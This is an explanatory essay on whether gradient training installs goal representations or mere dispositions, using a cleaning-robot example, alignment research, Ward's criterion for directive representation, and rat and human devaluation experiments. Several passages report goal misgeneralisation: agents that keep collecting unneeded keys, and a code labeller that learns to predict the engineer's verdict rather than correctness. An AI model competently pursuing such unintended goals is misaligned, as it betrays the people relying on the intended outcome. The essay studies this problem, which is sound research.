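# Goals or Dispositions: What Gradient Training Installs to Produce Goal-Directed Behaviour

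## Two ways to produce the same behaviour

Engineers build most modern AI systems by gradient training. They choose a numerical measure of how well a network performs, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal settings to improve that measure. Many of the resulting systems show goal-directed behaviour, which means they reliably bring about some outcome, such as a won game or a working program. A network might do this by representing the outcome internally and working out which actions would lead to it. Or it might have learned many responses, each tied to a kind of situation, that together happen to produce the outcome. Biologists and philosophers have debated the same question about animals for decades, with natural selection in place of the training algorithm.

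Suppose engineers put a cleaning robot with wheels, a camera and a gripper in a room with litter on the floor and a bin against one wall. Each time a piece of litter lands in the bin, the training software records a reward of 1. After many thousands of attempts, the robot clears the room every time. Google's *Robotic deep RL at scale* (2023) describes 23 real robots that learned similar work, sorting waste and recycling in the company's office buildings over two years. Google's engineers tested the system in 4,800 trials across 240 arrangements of the waste stations.

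At least two mechanisms could produce the clean floor. A disposition robot has learned to drive up to litter and grab it when litter is in view, and to drive up to the bin and release the litter when it is holding some and the bin is in view. It has no internal representation of litter being in the bin. A goal robot represents the state "litter in the bin", predicts where its possible actions would lead, and takes the ones it predicts will bring that state about. In the training room, the two robots follow the same paths and earn the same reward.

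Now someone moves the bin into the corridor and shuts the door, which the robot has never had to open. The disposition robot picks up a crisp packet, but no bin comes into view, so it has no response that fits and drives around holding the packet. If the door has a glass panel, the robot can see the bin, so it drives up to the glass and drops the packet at the foot of the door. The goal robot opens the door and carries the packet through, provided that it has some way of knowing where the bin went and how door handles work. If it didn't know how handles work, it would fail too, though probably in a different way, by pushing at the door or looking for another route. We therefore can't conclude much from a single failure about whether a robot has a goal or only dispositions.

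### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the strength of that connection, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The connection strengths, or weights, make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces or objects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that these detectors develop through training, without anyone writing them by hand.

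Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. For every parameter, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if that parameter rose very slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L(θ) the loss, ∇L(θ) its gradient and η the step size. If strengthening the connection between a litter detector and the gripper motor would lower the loss, the update strengthens it. The algorithm repeats this many times, usually on a small sample of the data at each step. Although the loss depends only on the network's output, the gradient also depends on the parameters that produce that output, so how the network currently works affects how the next step changes it.

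Reinforcement learning doesn't require correct answers for the network to copy. The network is a policy, which takes in what the robot senses and outputs a probability for each available action. The robot tries actions, some of which lead to reward, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable in similar situations. The algorithm uses the reward, but the network may never receive it as an input. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) makes a similar point about agent programs in general, noting that the performance measure is outside the program and that an agent can often do very well on it without any explicit knowledge of what it is.

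Developers first pretrain language models, the networks behind chatbots, on text. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the one that came next. Pretraining involves billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Further training then makes the model a usable product, often through reinforcement learning on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Unlike a robot that starts from random parameters, a pretrained network already has a good deal of information about doors, bins and people who want things when reinforcement learning begins.

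The training distribution is the range of situations that occur in a network's training and how often each occurs. For the cleaning robot, it consists of one kind of room, with the bin always in plain sight. The door was always there too, but no reward depended on it.

### Dispositions, goals and the range between them

An action disposition is a learned tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, without using any representation of an outcome. A goal representation is an internal state that represents an outcome and that the system uses to select actions that bring the outcome about. A robot that counted binned litter only for a report, and didn't use the count to choose its actions, would represent the outcome but have no goal representation in this sense.

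Russell and Norvig illustrated this old contrast in AI with an automated taxi. A taxi that runs on condition–action rules brakes when the brake lights ahead come on. A goal-based taxi could reach the same decision by reasoning that the car in front is about to slow down and that only braking will avoid a collision. If it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi updates its estimate of how well its brakes work and adjusts all the relevant behaviour, whereas the designer of the rule-based taxi has to rewrite many rules. The rule-based taxi also needs new rules for a new destination, because its rules about where to turn work for only one. Russell and Norvig concluded that the goal-based design appears less efficient but is more flexible.

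*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) puts this flexibility at the centre of what a goal is. Someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps starts to stretch. The goal combines with the new knowledge to change the person's behaviour, without any practice at the new behaviour. Goals also combine with one another in a way that behaviours do not. In one of the paper's examples, a rat has one route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the big cheese, so that it misses both small ones. If the rat combines the two goals first and then works out a route, it gets all three.

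Dispositions can still produce the same behaviour as a goal. Two mechanisms are functionally equivalent when they produce the same behaviour in every situation that training contained, though they may differ elsewhere. The extreme case is a lookup table that lists the right action for every possible history of inputs. Russell and Norvig grant that such a table does what the designer wants, but object that it would be too large (about 35<sup>100</sup> entries for chess), would take too long to fill in, and could not adapt if the environment changed. For any fixed and finite set of situations, enough dispositions can match whatever a goal representation would do. If the disposition robot had one more response, "litter in the gripper and a closed door in view, so press the handle", it too would get through to the corridor.

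The two mechanisms are the ends of a range. Russell and Norvig describe a rule-based agent that also tracks parts of the world it cannot currently see and how its actions change them. A cleaning robot of this design would remember where the bin stood but still choose its actions by rule, so it would have knowledge of the world without having a goal. A mixed robot might use a representation of "litter in the bin" to decide which way to drive, but rely on a disposition for grabbing litter. Or it might use the representation in large rooms and rely on dispositions in small ones.

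Systems whose engineers built in planning are near the far end. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give the example of PlaNet, an agent with one learned model of how the world responds to actions and another of how much reward a situation brings. At every step, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and estimates the reward along the way. Ordinary policy networks aren't built with these parts but could develop equivalents in their parameters, and Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks do. They also allow that one policy could have several goals, some intended and some not, which might conflict in unfamiliar situations much as human drives do.

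### What good behaviour in training shows

The mechanism matters in practice because it decides how behaviour carries over to new situations. Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a policy that did well in training can fail afterwards. It may become incompetent, like the disposition robot with its crisp packet, or it may competently advance an outcome that nobody intended, which is called goal misgeneralisation. They illustrate the second failure with an experiment by Langosco and others in which agents earned reward for opening boxes, each of which used up a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so picking up every key was always useful. When the experimenters made keys outnumber boxes, the agents kept efficiently collecting keys they didn't need. For an agent that plans, a better model of the world should fix incompetence, but if the goal is wrong, a better model may only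 help the agent pursue that goal more effectively.

A goal of having keys and a disposition to move towards any key in view could each make the key-collecting agents behave in much the same way. "Competent" therefore describes what the agents did without identifying the mechanism.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a study of a policy whose mechanism a person can read directly, because it is a decision tree, a branching set of if–then tests. The policy was trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava to avoid never moved. The learned tests solved that exact layout but had not generalised to the task of reaching the goal, as in the example of the moved bin. With an ordinary network, an engineer would have seen only that the task was solved. But if–then tests suit dispositions, so this result is weak evidence about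 what a large neural network would learn from the same training.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained neural-network agents to steer through small mazes to an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and each step before that gave a reward of −0.1. Most of the agents then went through a second round of training with a different target. Brown and Young tested each of 108 agents in mazes that held two objects, using 276 pairs in all. The objects included one colour and two shapes that these agents had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly orderly, even though training had not specified what to do in these mazes. When the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted, for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, which object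 the agent would reach more often.

The agents' preferences were less obvious from the training task. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first round persisted through the second, even for features that the second target lacked. So a robot trained with a green bin might later be drawn to bin-shaped things, or to something it had learned to approach before it ever saw a bin. A strong response to crosses and a weaker one to red things would produce a consistent ranking, just as represented goals would, so the choices Brown and Young measured don't show which of the two the agents had.

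Even if the robot does represent an outcome, that outcome could be "litter in the bin", "no litter on the floor" or the reward itself. If the bin were removed, a robot whose goal is a clear floor might push the crisp packet under a cupboard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals when exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution used in training. Suppose that one goal is intended, that pursuing the other elsewhere would lead to very poor results by the standard of the intended one, and that the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that the method may then return an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal in new situations. One of their examples is a system that learns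 to label computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict what the human engineer would say, and the difference appears only with bugs that the engineer would miss.

The proof applies to the disposition robot as well as the goal robot, because it defines an agent only by which policy it follows in which circumstances. It shows that good behaviour in training cannot alone guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but not how likely bad behaviour is. Its key assumption is that training does not favour any agent over another that does equally well, but gradient descent may strongly favour some. The starting point of training, the design of the network and the path of small steps could all make one solution much easier to reach than another. Inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on one solution rather than another that fits the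 data equally well.

### Three questions

When a disposition and a goal representation produce the same behaviour in training, researchers can try to tell them apart by moving the bin. Psychologists use a different test with rats. They make an outcome worthless to the rat and see whether it immediately stops working for that outcome. With a network, researchers can also look inside.

The two robots earn equal reward, so which one training produces must depend on inductive bias and the training distribution. A robot trained in a thousand buildings, with bins behind all sorts of doors, would need a great many separate responses to perform as well as one that represented where the litter should go. However, gradient descent might not find that representation.

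*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI training to evolution. In its example, many different sets of drives could lead an AI to paint a barn red in training, but they would lead to different behaviour later. Similarly, evolution "trained" early humans to reproduce, and they did, yet most people have no drive to have as many children as possible and were not very excited when sperm and egg banks were invented. This is good evidence that selection for an outcome need not install a desire for that outcome. It is much weaker evidence for dispositions over goals, because humans plainly do represent outcomes and plan for them, even though these are not the outcome they were selected for. Natural selection also works through the survival and reproduction of whole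 organisms, while gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for every parameter, and this difference may affect what each process tends to produce.

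## What makes an internal state a goal

While the cleaning robot works, thousands of numbers inside its network change, and many of them affect where it drives. A few might represent "litter in the bin", while others may only turn the left wheel. To claim that training has produced a goal, we need a criterion that separates these cases and that an experimenter can apply without already knowing which is which.

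### One outcome, several behaviours

Philosophers call a state descriptive if it carries information about the world, and directive if it shapes what a system does. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks when a directive state counts as a representation. The question comes from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asked what job a state must do inside a system to be a representation at all, and treated this as separate from what the state represents.

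If the standard for counting an internal state as a goal is too low, everything that influences behaviour will meet it. The heart reliably distributes oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to call a heartbeat a command to the blood. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts. Ward calls such states triggers. We can already explain them by cause and effect, and saying that the neuron represents the instruction "contract" adds nothing to the explanation.

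Representation helps explain a system's behaviour when the system reaches the same outcome even though the behaviour needed to reach it varies. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or pick it in the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have. A list of these behaviours would not explain why they all end with the ingredient in the kitchen. Ward therefore proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours.

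"Specific" means roughly that small changes to the state cause small changes in the outcome. The brain states that keep a person upright while throwing a ball don't represent the throw, because they contribute to many other actions in the same way. The word "could" means that a state qualifies even if circumstances have always called for the same behaviour, provided that it would produce different behaviour if an obstacle got in the way. For example, a robot's internal state could qualify even if the robot was trained in one room and never needed a second route.

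Ward considers the objection that any state passes if we divide behaviours finely enough. For example, someone could call beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute two ways for a heart to move blood. One possible reply is that the purpose of the explanation fixes how finely to divide. Another is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that receives the state treats them as different. Ward admits that the first reply makes representation relative to what we want to explain, and that the second may be circular.

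The objection applies to the disposition robot too. It drives up to litter from many starting points, with different wheel movements each time, so it may well represent a very small outcome, such as being next to the litter. But it does not represent litter being in the bin. So it makes little sense to ask whether a system has goals unless we name an outcome.

The criterion is also easier to meet than it may look. Ward would accept an animal's homing state as a representation if it prompted swimming in water and flying in air. But learning could have attached each response to the state separately, in which case the state would just trigger two dispositions. A stricter criterion would also require the system to choose a behaviour because of the outcome it predicts. Such a system can use means it has never practised for that outcome.

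### Whether anyone can measure goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. It criticises, among others, a behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system as more goal-directed the better we can predict its choices by assuming that it is maximising some score. A mouse that turns towards the cheese at every junction rates higher than one that wanders. But in a maze without cheese, no route is better than any other, so we can't use the measure to tell a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't.

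Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse is after. It could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and nobody could test every variant. This difficulty mostly concerns Ramsey's second question, about what a state represents. An experimenter can narrow the answer down by swapping the cheese for other foods. Even if the answer never matches an English phrase exactly, the mouse could still have a state that functions as Ward describes.

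Their objection to looking inside a system is that the same goal may be multiply realisable, meaning that different systems, or even different parts of one system, could implement it in very different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone can build a universal goal detector that reads parameters. But these networks only sorted points into classes, so they had no outcome to bring about, and the classifier had no data on how they processed inputs. Ward's criterion concerns a state's role, not its form, so very different implementations can meet it, though researchers may have to study each network separately.

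Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie in the environment. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. We can describe this mouse as seeking cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese. If someone put a yellow sponge in the maze, the mouse would presumably go for it, as we would predict from its internal state. Anyone who wants to predict how a trained system will behave in new surroundings needs to know about the internal part, whether or not they call it the goal.

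Rajcic and Søgaard cite a neuroscience finding that is harder to fit into either category. El-Gaby and colleagues found that cells in the brains of mice track how far the animal has got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a mouse can reach a goal by representing its progress, without representing the goal itself. A cleaning robot could work the same way if it had a state for "halfway through a delivery" but none for the delivered litter.

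### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes two ways goals could fit into a system. A clean system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, using a model of the world and reasoning about means. If training changes the contents of the slot, the same engine pursues the new goal just as skilfully. In a messy system, the apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a collection of context-specific dispositions and narrow motives that together earn high reward, so it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

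Carlsmith places humans somewhere in between. People can often do a decent job of a task they have never tried before, which suggests a general engine. But they also reach for cookies only when they walk past the jar, and an experienced bond trader relies on rules of thumb that would fail in another market. Skills and values mix too. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an animal-rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, and probably does it worse than an equally able person who enjoys the work, because compassion interferes with doing the job.

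The post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* counts an agent as goal-directed in its mechanism if we can roughly separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. That seems too strict as a test of having goals at all, since people might fail it. Ward's criterion applies to one state at a time, so a system that doesn't separate cleanly can still have some states that meet it and others that don't.

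### Hard cases

Raising an ordinary thermostat's set point by one degree makes the room about one degree warmer. The set point therefore makes a specific contribution to an outcome, but only in one way, by switching the heating on and off. Ward reaches the same verdict about the Watt governor, whose spinning arms adjust a steam engine's valve through a fixed linkage. If an engineer also connects the thermostat to an air conditioner and motorised blinds, one set point keeps the room at 20 °C in three different ways, and it is hard to see how Ward's criterion could exclude it. Perhaps we should accept that this thermostat has a minimal goal representation, even though it couldn't discover that opening a window would help.

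The digger wasp *Sphex* gave its name to the word "sphex-ish", which Carlsmith uses for systems whose apparent goals depend on brittle heuristics. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. When the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. It did this some forty times in a row. We would expect this if a cricket at the entrance simply triggers an inspection. Yet the wasp fetched the cricket from wherever Fabre had put it, so it may represent "cricket at the entrance" without representing "cricket in the burrow". Fabre also found that some wasps gave up the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in, so the species is not always this rigid.

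The complete lookup table that Russell and Norvig describe has an entry even for histories in which someone moves the bin, so it passes every behavioural test that the goal robot does. But each entry is a trigger. Changing one entry changes one action in one history, and no single change redirects the rest. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a pattern in data as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and supports predictions that are much better than chance. "It puts litter in the bin" is a real pattern in the table's behaviour, but the pattern plays no part in how the table selects actions. Any machine of practical size that behaved as well would have to use some regularity, though this could be a compact set of rules and need not be a goal.

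A traditional chess program searches through sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best prospects. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will pick moves that lead towards losing. The scoring function is about as clean a goal slot as exists. But many such programs take their opening moves from a stored book, and reversing the scores doesn't change those moves. When a program chooses moves without search, good play alone doesn't reveal what it represents. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes this point with a maze solver that may use good heuristics or a systematic search. A commenter replied that the two solvers would behave differently in some mazes, and that they only need to agree in the mazes used for training and testing.

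Someone who takes a cookie without having decided to still has many goals, perhaps including eating fewer cookies, but the action doesn't depend on them. So for people and animals, we have to ask whether a particular action depends on a goal, not whether the creature has goals.

### The devaluation test

A rat can't explain why it presses a lever, so psychologists developed a test that relies on behaviour alone. Adams and Dickinson (1981) used it in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, and Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the steps in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn either sugar or grain pellets, and received the other type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two types, until they refused to eat it. This was the earned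 type for the experimental group and the free type for the control group. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever but delivered no pellets.

The experimental group pressed less than the control group, though both should have pressed equally often if training had only strengthened a tendency to press. Adams and Dickinson found this difference whether the rats received the two foods on separate days or alternately within a session. The control rats had also been ill and had developed an aversion of similar strength, so illness in general can't explain the difference. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had later learned about the pellet.

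The test depends on withholding the pellets, because if pressing still produced them, a rat could learn from scratch that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. *Stimulus control of habits* reports such a case. In a test without rewards, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one, and they pressed less only when the pellets came back.

An animal can also fail the devaluation test because it hasn't yet learned that the outcome has lost its value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After one injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness, the rats performed the action nearer to the sugar less. They performed the earlier action less only if they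 had tasted the sugar again after the illness. Before tasting it again, the rats may have represented the sugar but at its old value. Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop in the later action to a different process, in which the expectation of food directly affects actions close to the food. So a drop in responding isn't always evidence that the animal evaluated the result of its action.

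### Overtraining in rats and people

More practice can remove the effect of devaluation. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe a 1982 experiment by Adams in which one group of rats made 100 rewarded lever presses and another made 500. After the food was devalued, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed as much as rats whose food had kept its value. The usual interpretation is that the second group's pressing had become a habit, triggered by the lever itself.

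Whether a rat's pressing is sensitive to devaluation depends on the reward schedule as well as the amount of training. According to Perez and Dickinson, the earliest devaluation experiments all failed to find this sensitivity, and all had used interval schedules, in which a press earns food only once some time has passed since the last reward. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of earning food. When later experiments matched the two schedules for rewards per press, only the rats trained on the ratio schedule were sensitive to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson explain this by how closely the rate of reward follows the rate of pressing. A rat that presses twice as fast on a ratio schedule gets twice as much food, but on an interval schedule pressing faster soon brings no extra food, so the rat has less opportunity to learn that its presses produce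 it.

Choice has a similar effect. Klossek and colleagues trained 42 children aged three and four to touch butterfly icons that played cartoon clips. Half always saw two icons, one for each cartoon, and half saw one icon at a time. After the children had watched about ten clips from each cartoon, the experimenters made one cartoon boring by playing its three clips five times. In a final minute without clips, the children trained with a choice preferred the icon for the other cartoon. The children trained on one icon at a time showed no such preference, although they had earned the same clips.

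Overtraining need not affect all of an animal's behaviour. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) describes mice whose lever-pressing became insensitive to devaluation after long training, while their licking and checks for food remained sensitive.

The effect of overtraining has been hard to find in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 with 31 participants. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to produce it, with 304 participants in all. The last two experiments in the table closely followed Tricomi's procedure. A Bayes factor above 1 means the data fit better with the assumption that the amount of training made no difference to the effect of devaluation than with the assumption that it did, and a value below 1 means the reverse.

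| Participants | Outcome | How it lost its value | Training compared | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock to either wrist | Experimenters disconnected one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.77 |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.71 |
| 43 | Pictures of coins worth points | Some coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.04 |
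| 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | Participants ate their fill of one snack | 1 or 3 days (about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) | 3.96 |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | Participants ate their fill of one snack | 1 or 3 days (about 2,100 or 11,400 presses) | 3.71 |

Devaluation reduced responding in all five experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, participants cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. The first two Bayes factors are too close to 1 to be much evidence either way, and the other three are moderate evidence that extra training made no difference. The hint of an effect in the noise experiment didn't follow the expected pattern, since the group with the most training was no less sensitive to devaluation than the group with the least.

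Other teams have also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, and some concluded that many participants form habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead of snacks, devalued one outcome by making it cost money, and again found no effect of overtraining among 107 people. In both their data and the other teams', participants who kept responding for the devalued outcome tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked less well, so they were probably still pursuing a goal.

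The effect seems to exist in people under some conditions. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) found it with a game on participants' phones, and *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found it with a maze task. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that experimenters don't always reproduce it even in animals. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) that a related test, in which responding now prevents the reward, also missed habits.

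A devaluation test is therefore more informative when behaviour changes than when it persists. If behaviour changes at once and the controls are good, that is strong evidence that it depended on a represented outcome. If behaviour persists, the reason could be a strong habit, weak control by goals (as de Wit and colleagues point out), or an outcome that never lost its value.

### Equivalent tests for networks

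An experimenter can't devalue an outcome for a network just by changing the reward function, which usually has no effect on the network once training has stopped. The network has to learn about the change in some other way. Suppose engineers train the cleaning robot to take cans to a red bin and paper to a blue one. In separate sessions without any litter, the robot learns that the red bin now tips everything onto the floor. The engineers then stop all training, bring back the litter and see whether the robot still takes cans to the red bin. A control robot learns the same thing about the blue bin.

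Many networks, however, keep nothing between sessions unless training changes their parameters. A robot run by such a network would fail for lack of memory, much like the rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again. The experimenter would have to supply the new information during the test, for example in the written instructions to a language model. Broken bins must also have been absent from training, because otherwise the robot could pass with a simple disposition to avoid them.

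An experimenter can also record and overwrite a network's internal states, which would be very hard to do in a rat. Suppose some of the robot's activations, the numbers that its units pass on, seem to represent where the litter should go. The experimenter replaces them with values recorded when the bin stood by the window, without changing the camera image. If the robot now heads for the window from any starting point, drives around a chair in its way and drops the litter there, the state plays the role Ward describes. Values recorded with the bin a metre further along should shift the drop point by about a metre. If the robot simply turns left wherever it is, the edited state is probably a trigger.

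Random edits of the same size are a sensible control, since any large disturbance may change behaviour. If the robot just breaks down, the experimenter learns little, because the edit may have produced a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. In a messy system, an edit might change where the robot drives but not what it grabs. Researchers have made similar edits in game-playing networks and language models.

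Another test is to remove the usual means. If its gripper jams, a robot that represents the outcome might push the litter with its body, provided it has learned elsewhere how objects move when pushed. This test can expose a state that merely switches between trained responses, like the homing state that prompts either swimming or flying, because such a state has no response for a situation that training didn't cover.

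### Why decoding is not enough

Researchers have to find a state before they can edit it, and they often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Suppose a probe predicts from the robot's activations, with 95% accuracy, whether there is litter in the bin. The activations then contain information about the litter, but the robot may not be using it, because the early layers pass on much of what the camera records. A probe might predict the colour of the walls just as well, though the colour doesn't affect what the robot does.

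The probe may also have detected a different property from the intended one. If the bin always stands against the same wall, "near the bin" and "near that wall" fit the labels equally well. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself by combining information that the network never combines. Nor does a failed probe show that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

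To find out whether the network uses the information, an experimenter has to change it and observe the robot's behaviour. If overwriting the pattern that the probe reads doesn't change the behaviour, the robot probably wasn't relying on that pattern, unless the network has a second copy elsewhere. If the behaviour does change, the pattern has some causal role, but that isn't enough to make it a goal, because the signal that turns the left wheel has a causal role too. The change is evidence of a goal if the robot then makes whatever movements are needed to reach the outcome that the new pattern represents.

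## How natural selection chooses between mechanisms with the same effect

A devaluation test can show that a rat's lever-pressing depends on a goal, but not why rats have goals as well as habits. Part of the explanation must be natural selection, because rats inherit the kind of brain that can have goals. A heritable trait tends to spread if animals with it leave more surviving descendants than animals without it. If two mechanisms always produced the same behaviour and used the same amount of energy, selection couldn't favour one over the other. Real mechanisms differ in how often they fail and how much energy they use, and some possible mechanisms may never have arisen in any ancestor.

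Philosophers and economists have used these differences to explain what an animal desires and why it has desires at all. A well-known argument about what animals desire concerns human parents.

### Two motives for looking after a child

Suppose a baby cries and its mother gets up to feed it. Either of two motives would lead her to do this. She might want the baby to be well for its own sake, or she might want relief from her own distress and believe that feeding the baby will end it.

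The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains the difference between instrumental and ultimate desires through practical reasoning, the process by which a desire and a belief produce another desire. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the bar on Main Street is the best place to get one comes to want to go there. This desire is instrumental because the person has it only as a means to the espresso. Practical reasoning does not produce or sustain an ultimate desire, so the person wants its object for its own sake. Not every desire can be instrumental, because the chain of reasons would then go on forever or in a circle.

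In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that natural selection probably gave human parents an ultimate desire for their children's well-being. They compared three possible designs. An altruistic parent has this ultimate desire. A hedonistic parent ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feels good when the child does well and bad when it does badly. A pluralistic parent has both motives.

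"Altruistic" here describes a motive. Biologists instead use the word for behaviour that lowers an animal's own fitness (roughly, how many descendants it will have) and raises another's. Parental care usually raises the parent's own fitness, so it is not normally altruistic in the biologists' sense, whatever the motive. As Stich explains in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), this made parental care a good test case, because Sober and Wilson could set aside the long dispute about whether biological altruism exists.

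Sober and Wilson compared the designs on availability, reliability and energetic efficiency. Availability matters because selection can only spread a mechanism that some ancestor already had. Reliability matters because a parent who fails to provide care may never have grandchildren. Efficiency matters because an animal can't use the energy it spends on building and running a psychological mechanism for anything else. They saw no reason to think that the altruistic design was less available to our ancestors or used more energy, so their case depended on reliability.

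Stich describes how each parent would reason. The altruistic parent believes that the child needs help, works out the best way to help, and wants to do whatever would help most. The hedonistic parent does the same, but the desire to help has to come from the desire for pleasure and freedom from pain. In one version, the parent expects to feel bad later if the child doesn't get help. In the other, the child's need makes the parent feel bad now, and the parent has to recognise the feeling, know its cause and believe that helping will end it. Sober and Wilson mostly argued against this second version.

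To illustrate the argument with made-up figures, suppose that each link in the process works 95% of the time. In the altruistic parent, the belief that the child needs help produces the desire to help directly, so the parent fails to want to help about 50 times in 1,000. In the hedonistic parent, the belief has to produce distress, and the distress has to produce the desire. Both links work with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, so this parent fails about 98 times in 1,000. A pluralistic parent has both routes and fails only when both fail. If the routes are independent, this happens with probability 0.05 × 0.0975, or about five times in 1,000.

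This ranking assumes that all the links are equally reliable. If each link in the hedonistic parent worked on 97.5% of occasions, the two together would be about as reliable as the altruistic parent's single link. The high figure for the pluralistic parent also assumes that the two routes fail independently. But both routes start from the belief that the child needs help, so a parent who sleeps through the crying won't help by either route.

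Sober and Wilson gave two further arguments against hedonism. First, the pleasure a hedonistic parent gets from seeing their children do well has to exceed the pleasure of chocolate ice cream or a head massage, and getting the strength of these feelings right may take some "tricky engineering". Second, a hedonistic parent who helps the child and doesn't feel any better may conclude that helping doesn't work. Instrumental desires tend to fade when the evidence goes against them, so the desire to help would last only if no evidence could remove the parent's illusion that helping makes them feel better.

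### Stich's objections

Stich accepts that the link from belief to distress will sometimes fail, but points out that selection has produced many links of this kind. For example, when people believe they are in danger, they feel fear, which makes them protect themselves. An ultimate desire to protect oneself in danger could, in principle, produce the same behaviour without the fear. Since people do feel fear, selection evidently doesn't always favour the design with fewer links, so Sober and Wilson needed a reason why parental care should be different.

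*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson 2001) describes an experiment by Bechara and colleagues which suggests that such links are important in human choice. People repeatedly took cards from four decks. Two decks made money overall, with small gains and occasional moderate losses. The other two lost money overall, with larger gains but occasional very large losses. Healthy people began to prefer the profitable decks before they could say why, and changes in their skin revealed an unconscious reaction against the losing ones. People with damage to a region at the front of the brain showed no such reaction, and kept choosing the losing decks even after they understood that these were worse. So a belief about what is best may not be enough to produce the right choice without a feeling. But the feeling could be part of how a desire for something else affects behaviour, so the experiment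 doesn't show that people ultimately want the feeling.

Stich gives a similar answer to the argument about strength. The sight of a tiger must, and does, cause far more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Stich also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with pointing out that altruistic parents have many other ultimate desires, so their desire to help the child must also be strong enough to outweigh them.

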